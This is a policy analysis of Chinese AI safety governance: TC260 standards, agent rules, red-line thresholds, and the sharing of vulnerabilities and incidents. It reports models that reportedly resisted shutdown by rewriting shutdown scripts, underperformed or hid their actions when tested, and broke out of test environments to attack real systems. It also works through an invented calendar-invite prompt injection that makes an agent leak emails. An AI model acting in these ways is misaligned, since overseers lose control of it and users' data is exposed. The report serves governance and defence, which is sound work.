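The categories cover far more than frontier risk. TC260 counts other countries' export controls as an inherent risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. According to OhmyNews, the categories also include ideological security, cultural diversity and the limits that carbon targets impose on AI. A standard could therefore implement part of the framework faithfully without making any model safer.

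The framework's treatment of frontier risk has changed a great deal in two years. The first version warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. But it treated loss of control as a future danger and put it last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education. For version 2.0, TC260 refined the categories and introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in that version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

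TC260 writes in version 3.0 that some models have reportedly refused to shut down and have rewritten or disabled the shutdown script to finish a task. Others have reportedly recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed their actions. There are also reports of models breaking out of test environments and attacking real systems to improve their scores. TC260 does not name the models, but the last description fits the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. TC260 now lists such behaviour among the inherent flaws of models, where a developer would look for faults to fix, and discusses cyberattacks by agents separately. The preface also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may fail to predict or control the result.

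TC260 criticizes both open and closed models. People can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't update every copy. Outsiders can't easily see or audit the safeguards of a closed model. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the criticism of open models matters more to them.

TC260 grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. OhmyNews reports five grades and says each industry is expected to add its own detailed rules. This approach suits a hospital's diagnostic system, but it could underrate a powerful model that a developer uses only internally, because such a model has few users and no public application. The Interim Measures do not cover such a model.

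An appendix on agents is more practical. It advises companies to give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and to have a person approve high-risk actions. It also advises them to cancel an agent's credentials and stop its remaining processes when they retire it. OhmyNews compares this to the way an employer hires, supervises and dismisses staff. Another company could copy these instructions directly, unlike the generic summaries on CAICT's disclosure website.

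### The working group of 2026

On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a working group for AI safety, WG9. Until then, a group on emerging technologies had handled most of this work along with other subjects, such as quantum computing. The chair of WG9 is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI lists four vice-chairs:

- Zhang Zhen, from CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team;
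- Wei Kai, from CAICT;
- Sheng Xiaobao, from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security;
- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

None of the five works for a technology company, though Zhou's laboratory develops its own models. Wei also holds posts at AIIA and on MIIT's standards committee, so if signatories of the AI Safety Commitments have a method that works, he can suggest it to either committee. TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, ranks above them all and is also a deputy director of the CAC, according to an agenda from SESEC (2026). Concordia AI has since joined WG9, so its favourable view of the group is partly that of a participant.

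At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise one another's test results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more immediate:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing how mature a company's AI security is;
- the security of human-like AI services, such as companions;
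- the safety of agents;
- safety guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

Agents are the only subject on this list with a clear connection to loss of control, and work on them has moved fastest. In early February 2026, thirteen companies signed agent safety commitments led by AIIA. At about the same time, OpenClaw, an agent that had spread rapidly in China, prompted official warnings. AIIA collected good practice from cloud providers and tested their services, while TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw. According to Concordia AI, TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents in general, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years.

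By the end of July, the authorities had approved a project for a mandatory national standard on agents, and standard setters had published draft requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). Drafting of the mandatory standard had begun by September. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

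The mandatory standard's content is not yet public, but related documents suggest what it may cover. Government policy from May 2026 requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Another proposed TC260 standard deals with the data that agents process. If an agent summarised a confidential record, the summary would need the same protection as the original, according to SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026). For high-risk operations, two people might have to check the agent's actions.

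### The Shanghai framework and its red lines

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. The framework is outside the standards system and addresses frontier risk more directly than the standards do. It covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

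The framework sets two kinds of threshold for these dangers. A red line marks a risk that the developer must not accept, and an earlier yellow line serves as a warning. If a model stays below the yellow line, the developer can release it in the usual way and keep monitoring it. If it falls between the lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and limit deployment. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment or development. The Seoul commitments also connect test results to decisions, but the AI Safety Commitments don't.

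The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the method to 18 leading models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for deception and scheming, and most models crossed the one for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and said they would need to study those threats in more depth.

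These results are now old. In September 2026, TC260 wrote that advanced models had repeatedly completed simulated multi-step cyberattacks and broken out of their test environments. The yellow line for cyberattacks was meant to give early warning of such abilities, so a developer would need to repeat the tests on each new model.

No company appears to have adopted the framework. Concordia AI, a co-author, named no adopter when it announced the launch, although it would have had good reason to mention one. Even CAICT's practice guide uses OpenAI's framework as its example instead. A company may be using the thresholds privately, but only the laboratory that helped write them has clearly applied them in public. Competition may be part of the reason, since a company that adopted the framework would be letting a rival model developer define when it should stop.

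Zhou leads both the laboratory and WG9, so he now has a way to bring the thresholds into a national standard. He has been proposing yellow and red lines since 2024. But WG9 does not mention such thresholds in any of its six priorities, and the state institutes and companies in TC260 would first have to agree on what counts as crossing one.

### The case for common standards and the objections

A common standard would help customers most by making companies' claims comparable. A bank choosing between two models could ask both suppliers to run the same test and report the result in the same form. But China may end up with two methods. In July 2025, six months after TC260 published its plan for AI safety standards, MIIT's committee issued its own. CAICT's project on risk management capability also looks similar to WG9's work on security maturity, and a company might have to pass both assessments.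 Wei Kai holds positions on both committees, which makes this duplication easier to avoid if the committees' parent agencies want to.

Standards could save smaller firms the cost of developing their own safety methods. A start-up that deploys an agent could take its list of permissions and shutdown steps from TC260's appendix instead of paying a consultant. Complying could still be expensive. If a standard required staff and audits that cost 2 million yuan a year (a hypothetical figure), a company with sales of 10 billion yuan would spend 0.02 percent of its revenue on them, while one with sales of 20 million would spend 10 percent. Graded requirements would reduce the burden on small firms, but the grades would also need to reflect what a model can do, because a small company can release a dangerous model.

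The difference in cost is one reason to worry about who writes the standards. Large companies can spare engineers for months of meetings, and they may favour requirements that they already meet. The companies that helped draft the January 2026 practice guide fit this concern, but state institutes outnumber them, and the list of drafters does not prove that any company shaped a rule in its own favour. Large developers also know how their systems fail, so excluding them would probably make the standards worse. TC260 could publish the comments it receives and explain which ones it accepted.

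The CAC's rules on AI companions give some idea of how regulation changes when regulators consider feasibility. Between the draft of December 2025 and the final version of April 2026, the CAC and other agencies exempted many everyday tools and dropped a requirement for a person to take over in a crisis. Concordia AI considers the final version generally easier for companies to follow. But the agencies also strengthened the protection of children and banned virtual partners for minors. WG9's planned standard on human-like services will probably fill in the details.

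CAICT also has a conflict of interest. It is preparing standards for ethics review and has said it will explore opening a centre that offers such reviews. An organisation that sells assessments benefits when the standard requires more of them. The ethics rules prevent a centre from checking its own work by forbidding it to do both the initial review and the expert review of the same high-risk project, but they do not stop the centre's parent from helping to write the standard.

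Standards are often slow to be revised, and TC260's are no exception. By April 2026 it still had not updated its plan for AI safety standards to match version 2.0 of the framework, which was then seven months old. Version 3.0 followed in September. Practice guides are quicker, and TC260 issued one on responding to AI emergencies a week after version 2.0, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Stable duties, such as testing before release, probably belong in a mandatory standard, and the list of attacks in a guide that TC260 can revise every few months.

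The emphasis on content safety may be harder to change. Regulators have years of experience in judging prohibited output, and companies already have filters and staff to handle it. Drafters can therefore agree on a content standard far more easily than on a test for deception, for which researchers are still developing methods. The mandatory standard on agents will help show whether this emphasis is changing. If it requires developers to prove that they can stop an agent that resists shutdown, Chinese companies will have a binding duty on one kind of loss of control. If it mainly covers permissions, data and prohibited content, each company will still decide for itself how to handle most of the dangers in the Shanghai framework.

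## Sharing vulnerabilities and incidents

Standards take months to write, so they do little for a company that needs to know about an attack discovered last week. CAICT's January 2026 report described such knowledge as scattered among Chinese companies. It also found that the companies had no common platform for sharing it and no agreed process for reporting, assessing and repairing risks. Each company follows its own procedure, and these procedures do not work well together. According to CAICT, some risks keep spreading because companies assess them too late or repair them only partly.

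CAICT had opened a database of flaws in AI products a month earlier, on 12 December 2025, under the guidance of MIIT's cybersecurity administration (智通財經, 2025). It planned to collect and verify reports and urge the makers of the products to fix the flaws. CAICT's January report says the database sets rules for how security companies and independent researchers submit flaws and how it rates their value, but still concludes that the industry lacks a sharing platform. Both can be true if the database only passes each report from the person who found the flaw to the company that has to fix it, so that a rival with the same weakness doesn't learn about it.

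On 22 September 2026, a conference on vulnerability analysis announced the first organisations to give technical support to a newer database, the "national AI security vulnerability database", according to Venustech's *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位* (2026). Venustech, a Chinese cybersecurity company, was one of them. There is no public sign that either database lets developers read about one another's incidents, so the gap that CAICT described in January seems to remain.

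### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose that a developer, Company A, finds that text hidden in a calendar invitation can make its office agent forward the user's recent emails to a stranger. The attack works in 40 of 100 attempts. Company A suspects that rival agents have the same weakness. (The company, the flaw and all the figures in this example are invented.)

An exchange would first have to decide whether this flaw is reportable. The international catalogue of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), covers weaknesses in a product that compromise its confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* points out that hostile prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but do not fit this definition. Company A's flaw is hard to classify for the same reason. It leaks private emails, but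 no line of code is wrong, because the model followed text that it should have ignored.

CAICT describes a more ordinary software flaw in Ollama, a program that many organisations use to run DeepSeek's models on their own computers. By default, Ollama left a network port open and asked for no password, so a stranger could steal data, feed the system false information or make it stop working. An administrator can fix this by closing the port. An exchange that accepted only such flaws would miss much of what is new about AI, but accepting every successful jailbreak would overwhelm it. A reasonable rule would be to accept any failure that, like Company A's, others can reproduce, could cause real harm, and may affect another company's product.

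Whoever receives vulnerability reports needs enough staff to check them. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes a batch of 55 CVE entries from a single online source. The software company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of them, yet they reached the American government's official database, and one received the maximum severity score of 10. At an assumed two hours per report, checking the batch would have taken 110 hours and found one real flaw. The number of genuine reports is growing too. A Cisco engineer counted an average of 174 new CVE entries a day in early 2026, up from 132 a year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

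Company A therefore sends the hidden text, the version of its agent, the settings and the number of attempts. The receiver repeats the attack on Company A's agent, then tries it on agents from five other developers. It works on the agents from Companies B and C.

CAICT has the contacts and much of the expertise for this job, but companies may not want an arm of the ministry to hold records of their unpublished failures. A security firm could check the reports under contract and give CAICT only totals. The firm would also need strict rules to keep it from selling what it learned to other clients.

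Leaving out Company A's name would not be enough to hide its identity. If only three Chinese companies sold agents that read calendar invitations, the other two could make a good guess. The receiver should keep the name so that it can ask questions, but omit it from the warning, along with the launch date, customers and distinctive product features. Companies B and C still need the hidden text and the conditions in which it worked. Removing commercial details does not usually make a warning less useful, but without the technical details it would be as generic as the summaries on CAICT's disclosure website.

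Companies B and C should hear about the flaw on the day the receiver confirms it, because anyone who discovers the attack can use it against them. The other members can hear a day or two later, with enough detail to test their own products, and the public can hear once most users have a fix. If Company B's agent runs on an open-weight model, customers who run their own copies also need to know.

How long the repair takes depends on the flaw. CAICT reports that the winning system in an American government competition found and repaired software vulnerabilities in 45 minutes on average. Teaching a model to ignore hidden instructions takes longer, and the new training can make it worse at other tasks. In the meantime, Company A could make its agent ask the user before it sends any email.

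Two weeks later, Company A reports that it has retrained the model. The receiver repeats the original attack 100 times, and it never works. The receiver then hides differently worded text in an attached document, and the agent forwards emails in 12 of 100 attempts. Company A has repaired only one example of the flaw, the kind of incomplete repair CAICT complains about. If Company A could close the case itself, the other members would copy a defence that does not work.

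### Reporting software flaws to the state

China already has a compulsory system for reporting vulnerabilities in ordinary software. The government issued its Regulation on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July 2021, and Bitsight's *Red Vulns Rising* describes strict rules on which flaws people may publish and how. Under the regulation, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product has two days to report it to MIIT. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

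MIIT's first reporting websites covered general internet products, phone apps, industrial control systems and smart cars. The South China Morning Post reported that state-backed institutions run them. CAICT's AI database extends this system, which 智通財經 describes as one general database and five specialised ones.

Two other national databases overlap with it. CNCERT, the national emergency response team, controls the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), which the American security company Bitsight describes as a conventional catalogue that warns defenders about newly published flaws. The other database, CNNVD, has its own numbering and holds different information. Bitsight believes that CNNVD is designed to supply flaws for China's offensive hacking. A developer that shared this belief would have good reason to report no more than the law required.

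CNNVD also publishes warnings. On 2 April 2026 it issued a bulletin about a surge in AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). The bulletin came out while officials were concerned about the agent OpenClaw, and companies that had never joined AIIA could read it.

At least one Chinese model developer now reports flaws on a large scale. Z.ai, the international brand of Zhipu, has a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and rates 1,097 of them as critical or high. It has made 53 of them public, about 2 percent. The average flaw had existed for 26.6 years before discovery, and the oldest dates from 1981. The latest public entries are for flaws in other organisations' software, including the Linux operating system and Apple's Safari browser, and most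 have both CNNVD and CVE numbers.

AIIA could use a similar ledger for flaws in models. Outsiders would see how many reports were open and how serious they were, without learning how to carry out the attacks. However, Zhipu's ledger does not show the weaknesses of its GLM models. Announcing faults in Linux is much less embarrassing for a company than announcing faults in its own products.

### TC260's guide to AI emergencies

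The vulnerability rules deal with faults that someone could exploit. In September 2025 TC260 published a practice guide for the next stage, when an AI service has already caused or suffered harm. Concordia AI describes three types of incident:

- content incidents, in which a service produces harmful or illegal information, including instructions for hacking or stealing data;
- data incidents, such as leaks, tampering and poisoned training data;
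- cyberattacks, such as altering a model or making the service unavailable.

A company grades an incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Level 1, the most serious, covers incidents such as AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data would be level 2, and levels 3 and 4 cover smaller incidents.

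In the process Concordia AI describes, a company prepares for incidents by forming a response team, deciding who may escalate a problem, holding drills and keeping its test questions up to date. It also monitors the model's inputs and outputs and sets up automatic alerts. When an incident occurs, the company classifies it, starts the response plan and limits the damage, if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model. It notifies regulators of significant incidents. Afterwards it audits its response and shares what it has learned, but these steps are meant to improve the company's own plans and training, and Concordia AI mentions no channel for sharing with competitors.

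This guide would have been useful if Company A's agent had forwarded thousands of users' emails. It is less suited to the dangerous flaw that Company A's own testers found before anyone was harmed. All three measures of severity depend on damage or on the importance of what is affected, so a near miss could easily receive the lowest grade or none. Near misses are often the best cases to share, because a company can describe one without admitting that it harmed its customers.

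The guide covers frontier risk even less. Concordia AI found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks but none to loss of control or other dangerous misuse. A model that disabled its shutdown script during an internal test would not clearly belong to any of the three types. TC260 described such behaviour in its safety framework a year later, so it has a reason to revise the guide. Still, Concordia AI reasonably argues that teams and reporting channels built for data leaks could later handle more serious dangers.

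A month after the guide appeared, legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article calls for better risk monitoring and safety oversight, but Concordia AI notes that it creates no new binding duties for developers.

### Warning the authorities and warning rivals

A regulator and a competitor need different information about the same incident. Here is how two reports on the calendar attack might differ, supposing that some users had lost emails:

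| Part of the report | For a regulator | For rival developers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Judge the harm and whether the company met its duties | Find and fix the same weakness |
| Company's name | Necessary | Can be left out |
| Damage | Number of users, type of data, losses | Seldom needed |
| Attack | Enough to judge the danger | Enough to repeat the test |
| Defence | What the company has done | What worked, what failed and any side effects |
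| Next step | Possible orders or penalties | Each company tests its own product |

A report written for a regulator may therefore be useless to other developers even if the regulator passes it on. Company A could accurately report that 3,000 users lost emails and that it suspended the service, but Company B would still not know how to protect its own agent. A regulator could also learn little from a full technical report about whether the victims had received a warning.

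Reporting to government has a large advantage in reach. CAICT's account of the Ollama flaw comes from a public notice by China's national cybersecurity notification centre. Hospitals, universities and small firms that ran Ollama could act on the notice, though few of them would belong to a developers' exchange. Attackers also read public notices, but this mattered less for Ollama because users could protect themselves by changing a setting. If the flaw is in a model and nobody has a fix, a confidential warning to the affected developers is safer.

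Official channels can also be slow to warn rival companies. Suppose Company A reports its flaw within two days, and officials publish a warning after 30 days, once Company A has a fix. Companies B and C would have spent four weeks exposed to an attack the authorities already knew about. Officials could warn them privately during that time, but would first have to recognise that other models shared the flaw, and CAICT's description of its database does not mention testing reported attacks on rival products.

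Neither version of the safety pledge requires developers to warn one another about flaws in their own models. The official channels don't prevent such warnings, but a company may have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### The Frontier Model Forum

American developers have tried to share information directly with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and CAICT cites it as an example of how an industry can share information about risk. According to CAICT, the members worked together on a procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities in frontier models, and they share cases from red-teaming. CAICT calls this "semi-public" sharing of experience. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

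The main difference from the Chinese channels is that the Forum's members also share information about dangerous capabilities. If a developer discovered that its new model could help a beginner make a pathogen, CAICT's database would not cover the discovery because the software would have no flaw, and TC260's guide might not apply if nobody had been harmed. The Forum's members could still warn one another to test for the same ability.

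The Forum also differs in that the developers founded it themselves, so a member can describe a failure to the others without sending it to an arm of the ministry that oversees its industry. The disadvantage is that a private group can keep its warnings from everyone else, including smaller developers, customers and the authorities.

How well the exchange works is much harder to judge. CAICT does not say how many reports there were or how long they took to reach other members, and it gives no example of a member repairing a model because of another's warning. Its source for the disclosure procedure is a Microsoft page from October 2023, when the Forum was a few months old. The Forum has gone further than AIIA in agreeing on what to share, but that agreement does not prove that members tell one another about their worst failures. Both groups could make this easier to judge by publishing yearly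 totals, such as the number of warnings sent and the number that led another member to change a product.

### Exchange across borders

Attacks on models can cross borders, especially when developers in one country build on open-weight models from another. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, proposes a global framework for "threat information sharing". It also calls for shared platforms for safety tests and emergency response. Concordia AI notes that the conference, not the central government, issued the plan, and that no public body was responsible for carrying it out. Without such a body, a developer would not know where to report a vulnerability or incident.

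During the same conference, Concordia AI, two Tsinghua University centres and several Western institutions held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, with participants from companies and research institutes. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. Someone may therefore have described a real incident in private, but the public account records only that they met.

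On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The main presentations covered national AI capabilities, safety benchmarks and a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is, and the open discussion covered evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards and the role of safety institutes. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, who opened the event, argued that safety depends on open methods, shared standards and reproducible tests.

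These are useful subjects, and people who have met are more likely to contact each other in an emergency. But the institute's account mentions no incident at a power station or bank, no exchange of data between participants and no contact point for future warnings. After the event, CnAISDA said it planned to research evaluation, work on standards and hold more dialogue.

Efforts to count incidents have made more progress. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, proposed a common reporting format in February 2025. Using data from the OECD's monitor, which gathers incidents from the news, Zeng, Wang and colleagues found in a report for the World Internet Conference that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of the rise may reflect greater press interest in AI. News reports also miss failures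 that companies discover privately, and they rarely describe an attack in enough detail for another developer to test for it.

Zhipu's ledger is better evidence that technical information can cross the border, because it includes a Safari flaw that has since received an international CVE number. China's 2021 regulation allows Zhipu to report an unpublished Safari flaw to Apple but not to OpenAI. A Chinese company that joined an international exchange would therefore have to withhold unpublished software flaws, even from members whose products used the same software. It is less clear whether the ban covers a weakness in a model's behaviour, such as Company A's agent obeying a calendar invitation. Until regulators clarify this, a cautious legal department would probably advise the company to send nothing.

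## How competition limits cooperation

A developer that warns its rivals about a flaw helps companies that are trying to take its customers. The warning may also reveal something about its next product or give a regulator grounds for a fine. These drawbacks help explain why Chinese developers tell one another so little, but the drawbacks are much greater for some kinds of information than for others.

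### Price wars and release races

Chinese developers released five prominent models in eight weeks in the summer of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026). They were Zhipu's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.5. At that pace, if a company had spent four more weeks on safety tests, about two rivals would have launched first. To attract developers, a new model had to be cheaper than DeepSeek's or more capable. One complex task cost 3 cents on V4 Flash and $3.15 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

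*AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported in June that companies were offering discounts to win market share. Analysts expected more cuts because models were becoming more alike and cheaper to run. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and general assistants, and rely increasingly on foreign customers. Semafor's *China's AI giants target enterprise profits* warns that the price war could erode margins further. A company with thin margins has little money for safety work that customers do not pay for, though no developer has publicly said it cut its safety budget to lower prices.

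There is some evidence of a release race. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a developer that released an open-weight model after judging it safe under its own framework. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without publishing comparable evaluations. They may have tested their models privately and had probably planned the launches for months. But neither company lost its place in the market by publishing less than its rival.

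The government has tried to restrain the price war. Newsit's *Η Κίνα καλεί την Alibaba και άλλες πλατφόρμες να σταματήσουν* (2026) reports that on 13 February 2026 the market regulator summoned Alibaba, Douyin, Meituan and other platforms and told them to stop "involution-style" competition, in which companies waste resources on price cuts without becoming more productive. The Russian site vc.ru, citing Bloomberg, reports that the order also covered AI companies. Four months later Jiang was still describing a deepening price war, so the order seems to have had little effect on model prices.

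### Trade secrets

A safety report can reveal a company's plans. CAICT writes in its January 2026 report that a developer's risk criteria determine how much risk it will accept and how it develops its business. If a company told its rivals that it would not release an agent that could make payments without approval, they could guess that it was building one. If it shared the examples it used to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones, rivals could save money by copying them.

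Secrecy harms safety even between companies that do not compete. CAICT notes that a business building on someone else's model often knows little about the model's data or technical design. The business can add filters or a database of reliable facts, but it cannot repair faults inside the model.

Companies can share attacks more easily than defences. Hidden text that fools an office agent has little commercial value to the company that found it, but the data and training method behind a good defence may have taken months to develop. If an alliance asks for both at once, companies will probably share neither.

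### The price of an admission

A company that describes a failure may be admitting to an offence. Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content, so a developer that explains exactly when its labels get lost could help its rivals but risk a penalty. According to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest, the CAC penalised the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina for labelling violations in spring 2026 and was moving from warnings to penalties. ByteDance owns all three apps and would now have good reason to consult its lawyers before telling an alliance about a labelling problem.

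Developers that disclose safety problems also risk bad publicity. Graylin and colleagues found that several Chinese AI companies were listing or preparing to list their shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, and a company about to sell shares will be especially reluctant to volunteer bad news.

### Unequal staff and computing power

In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly set up a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Douyin, its video business (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department*, 2026). The department grew out of a data team from 2023, and its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data and checking its quality. ByteDance would need much of this work even if it had no interest in safety, so the size of such a department is a poor guide to how many people test models for danger. Still, a start-up with a few dozen engineers could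 not create a similar department.

Computing power is also scarce. Chinese practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that engineers spent a lot of time adapting models to them. Several people argued that developers short of chips are more likely to cut corners on safety. They have an interest in saying so, since they also want the United States to relax its export controls. But the argument is plausible, because a chip that is running safety tests cannot train the next model or serve customers at the same time.

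The shortage affects some companies more than others. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, reports that large firms increasingly buy Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips directly, which concentrates demand. DeepSeek is a partial exception among the younger companies because it raised 50 billion yuan, including 30 billion from major institutional investors and the Chinese government. A company with many testers and chips would expect to learn little from a small rival's reports, while the rival would learn a lot from the larger company's. The larger company will therefore see an exchange that demands equal contributions as unfair.

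### Open weights

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model or keep others from removing its safeguards. A rival's warning is therefore less useful once the weights are public, and a leaked warning does more damage because attackers can keep using it against the old copies.

Other companies can also build their products on the copies. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Meta's open-weight Llama. A developer that finds a fault in its own open model may not know which rivals' models have inherited it.

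Chinese developers have strong reasons to accept these problems. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that openness helps to offset a shortage of computing power and gives domestic chipmakers a model to optimise their products for. A free model can also make an obscure laboratory famous. But *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, reports that Moonshot's technicians said their research team favoured open models while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, expects rising training costs to make closed models more tempting.

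Open weights also make some kinds of cooperation easier. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* points out that they reduce the duplicated cost of training and help the whole industry follow best practice. Defenders can use the models too. According to Graylin and colleagues, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, after an American closed model had refused to help.

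The government has so far not treated open release as too dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers this from officials' decision to let companies publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But Cheung and Wang see a tiered system emerging, with free release for basic models, security reviews for frontier models and a domestic-only rule for the most sensitive ones. China had adopted new export controls on AI by late October 2026, though Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight release. A compulsory review would change the release race because every developer of a frontier model would have to wait, including those that had never signed a pledge.

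### A simple model of sharing

Game theory can show when a company that cares only about its own interests would share. Suppose two developers decide at the same time whether to give each other safety information. Receiving a rival's information is worth b, and sharing one's own costs k. With the illustrative values b = 10 and k = 4, one company's results are:

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
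|---|---|---|
| Company shares | b − k = 6 | −k = −4 |
| Company withholds | b = 10 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is better off by 4 if it withholds. The rival reasons the same way, so neither shares and each gets 0, although each would have got 6 if both had shared.

The result can change if the companies meet again and again. Suppose that each shares as long as the other does, and that a company that withholds even once never receives anything again. Let w be the weight a company places on the next round compared with the present one, so that a benefit of 10 in the next round is worth 10w today. A company that always shares gets b − k in every round, which adds up to (b − k)/(1 − w). A company that withholds gets b now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if

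(b − k)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ k/b.

The threshold is 0.4 when k = 4 and 0.9 when k = 9. A company that places a weight of 0.5 on the next round would therefore share when k = 4, because withholding would save it 4 now but lose it future benefits worth 6. It would withhold when k = 9, because doing so would save it 9 now and lose it future benefits worth only 1.

An attack that a company found in an afternoon might resemble the first case, and a training method that gives it an advantage over its rivals might resemble the second. The obstacles above mostly make k larger. A crowded market can also reduce w, because a company that may not survive has less reason to protect its reputation. If a developer cared as much about the next round as the present one but had only a 60 percent chance of still being in business, w would be 0.6. Graylin and colleagues report that the Shanghai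 conference displayed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. Yet new competitors are still arriving. Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that have begun developing models, and the existing developers have no record of exchanging safety information with them.

The model omits the harm that one company's accident does to all the others. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) argues that incidents involving powerful open-weight models would probably cause a public backlash and endanger open models in general. A company that helps a rival avoid such an accident also protects itself. If that protection were worth 3 per round, the net loss from sharing would fall from 9 to 6 and the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6. If it were worth more than 9, the company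 would share even in a single round. But when there are many developers, each may hope that another will send the warning.

The model also assumes that everyone notices when a company withholds. In practice, nobody outside a developer knows about a flaw it has not reported. If the others discovered withholding in only one round in four on average, the threshold for k = 4 would rise from 0.4 to about 0.73. Punishment is also a weak point, because AIIA's pledge has no rule for expelling a member, and permanently cutting off a careless developer might make its products more dangerous for everyone.

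Finally, the threshold differs between companies. Suppose a large developer expects to gain only 5 from its rivals' information and to lose 4 by sharing its own. Its threshold would be 0.8. For a start-up that gains 10 and loses 2, the threshold would be only 0.2. The start-up would want an exchange that the large developer might refuse to join.

### What the Anti-Monopoly Law allows

Competitors that cooperate also have to avoid forming a cartel. Article 14 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law requires trade associations to strengthen self-regulation in their industries, according to China Daily's translation, *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022). But Article 17 forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices, limit output or sales, divide markets, restrict the development of new technology or products, or organise a joint boycott. Article 21 forbids trade associations from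 organising such agreements.

Chinese associations have crossed this line in the name of self-discipline. In *行业协会的反垄断法规制* (2008), the legal scholar Chen Chengtang discusses the Nanjing Declaration of 2007, in which fourteen dairy companies promised to stop selling below cost, offering special discounts and giving away gifts with their products. They signed it before the Anti-Monopoly Law came into force. An AI alliance that made a similar promise in response to the current price war would take a serious legal risk, even though the market regulator wants companies to compete less fiercely on price.

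*关于行业协会的反垄断指南* (2024), guidelines from the State Council's antitrust commission, explains that a forbidden agreement can be oral, and that companies can break the law by coordinating their behaviour without an explicit agreement. Companies do not break the law if they behave alike because each decided independently. The table applies these rules to AI safety.

| What developers might do | Likely legal risk |
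|---|---|
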